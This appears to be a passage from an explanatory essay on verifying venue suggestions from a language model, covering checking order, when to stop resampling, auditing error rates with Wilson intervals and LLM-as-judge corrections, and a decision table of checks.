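The saving has a drawback if the organiser sees the unchecked list first. Her favourite fails the check 18 per cent of the time, or 27 per cent if defective venues have the ranking advantage. She may already have told colleagues about it, and withdrawing an option can shift people's choice towards a similar one. A decision aid can avoid this by checking venues in ranked order before it shows her any.

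Stopping at the first venue that passes works if the ranking is fixed, but checks often reveal new facts that may change it. If the top venue turns out to cost €580 instead of €400, it is still within budget but may no longer be the best. The organiser can check three venues and compare them with about a third of the work of checking all ten. Checking all ten makes sense when a program can do it in seconds, or when the organiser wants to compare every venue herself.

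### When to stop looking

If no venue passes, the organiser could keep asking the model for ten more until one does. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this approach with computer programs, where models kept writing programs until one passed a set of tests. More attempts could not make a passing program less likely to be wrong. When wrong programs were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models.

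They also point out that problems needing many attempts tend to be harder, and so more likely to produce wrong answers that pass. The same applies to venues. Suppose that 15 per cent of suggested venues are defective for nine requests in ten, and 70 per cent for the tenth, perhaps because the town has few accessible rooms. If the first venue passes, it has a 2.6 per cent chance of being defective. If the first three fail and the fourth passes, the fourth has a 14 per cent chance of being defective, because three failures make it more likely that the request is a difficult one.

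Whether to show that fourth venue depends on how much harm a mistake would do, just as the penalty for wrong answers determines when a model should guess. If a failed booking does ten times as much harm as a good suggestion does good, a venue is worth showing only if its chance of being defective is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The decision aid should then confirm the fourth venue with an independent check or leave it out.

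### Auditing the error rate

The charity can find out how well its checks work by having a person investigate a random sample of venues. Suppose that person investigates 200 venues that passed and finds 4 defective, or 2 per cent. With a small sample, the interval around this figure matters as much as the figure itself. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, among others:

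[ p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found defective, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Wilson's formula gives 0.8 to 5.0 per cent. The more common formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.1 to 3.9 per cent, and its upper limit is too low. The common formula fails when the sample contains no defective venues. For 0 out of 50, it gives 0 to 0 per cent, while Wilson's gives 0 to 7.1 per cent.

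These formulas assume independent venues, so it is better to pick one venue from each of 200 lists than ten from each of 20. If venues on the same list had a correlation of 0.2, the formula used for correlated judges shows that picking ten per list would give only as much information as about 71 independent venues.

The charity should also investigate some rejected venues, because a sample of passed ones can't show how many good options the check is rejecting. If 24 out of 100 rejected venues turn out to be sound, the charity can combine the two samples to estimate the share of defective venues the check catches. About 82 per cent of all suggestions passed and 2 per cent of those were defective, which is 1.6 per cent of all suggestions. About 18 per cent failed and 76 per cent of those were defective, which is 13.5 per cent of all suggestions. The check therefore caught roughly 89 per cent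 of the defective venues (13.5 out of 15.1). The person who labels the venues should not see the check's result, because it could influence the label.

An LLM could label far more venues, but its own errors then widen the interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

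In this formula, p is the share of n venues that the LLM accepts, and θ is the corrected share of sound ones. A person has labelled m₀ defective and m₁ sound venues. Among these, the LLM rejects a share q₀ of the defective venues and accepts a share q₁ of the sound ones. Suppose q₀ is 0.90, q₁ is 0.95, and m₀ and m₁ are both 100. If the LLM then labels 2,000 venues that passed the check, the defective share of 2 per cent still has a margin of about 5 percentage points either way. The 200 human labels alone gave a narrower interval. When defects are rare, the charity should spend its labelling time directly on the venues it shows.

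A new model needs a new sample because error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

### A decision table for the venue

| Failure | Check | What to record | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated option | Look for the venue in a current directory | The name the model wrote, the matching entry and the date | Remove it, but try again if the directory didn't respond |
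| Infeasible option | Ask the venue about the date, capacity and full price, and again before paying | The answer, who gave it and when | Remove it, or list it separately if another date would work |
| Unsupported option | Look for recent photographs or an access survey, or ask someone at the venue | The source of each important claim | Remove it if the claim concerns a condition; otherwise delete the claim and rank again |
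| Omission or repetition | Compare the list with a directory, and compare addresses | Which areas and sources the search covered | Add missing venues and merge duplicates |
| Instability | Repeat the request | The prompt, model version, date and each list | Merge the lists and check the new venues |
| Errors in the checks | Have a person label random samples of passed and rejected venues | The verdict, the label and the interval | Improve the check, or add one that uses a different source |

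The decision aid should return only the venues that pass, even if there are just three, and if none passes it should explain what ruled them out. A message such as "I checked ten venues, and seven were full on 12 March" gives the organiser a reason to ask about another date, whereas a doubtful venue included as the tenth option might cost her the deposit.
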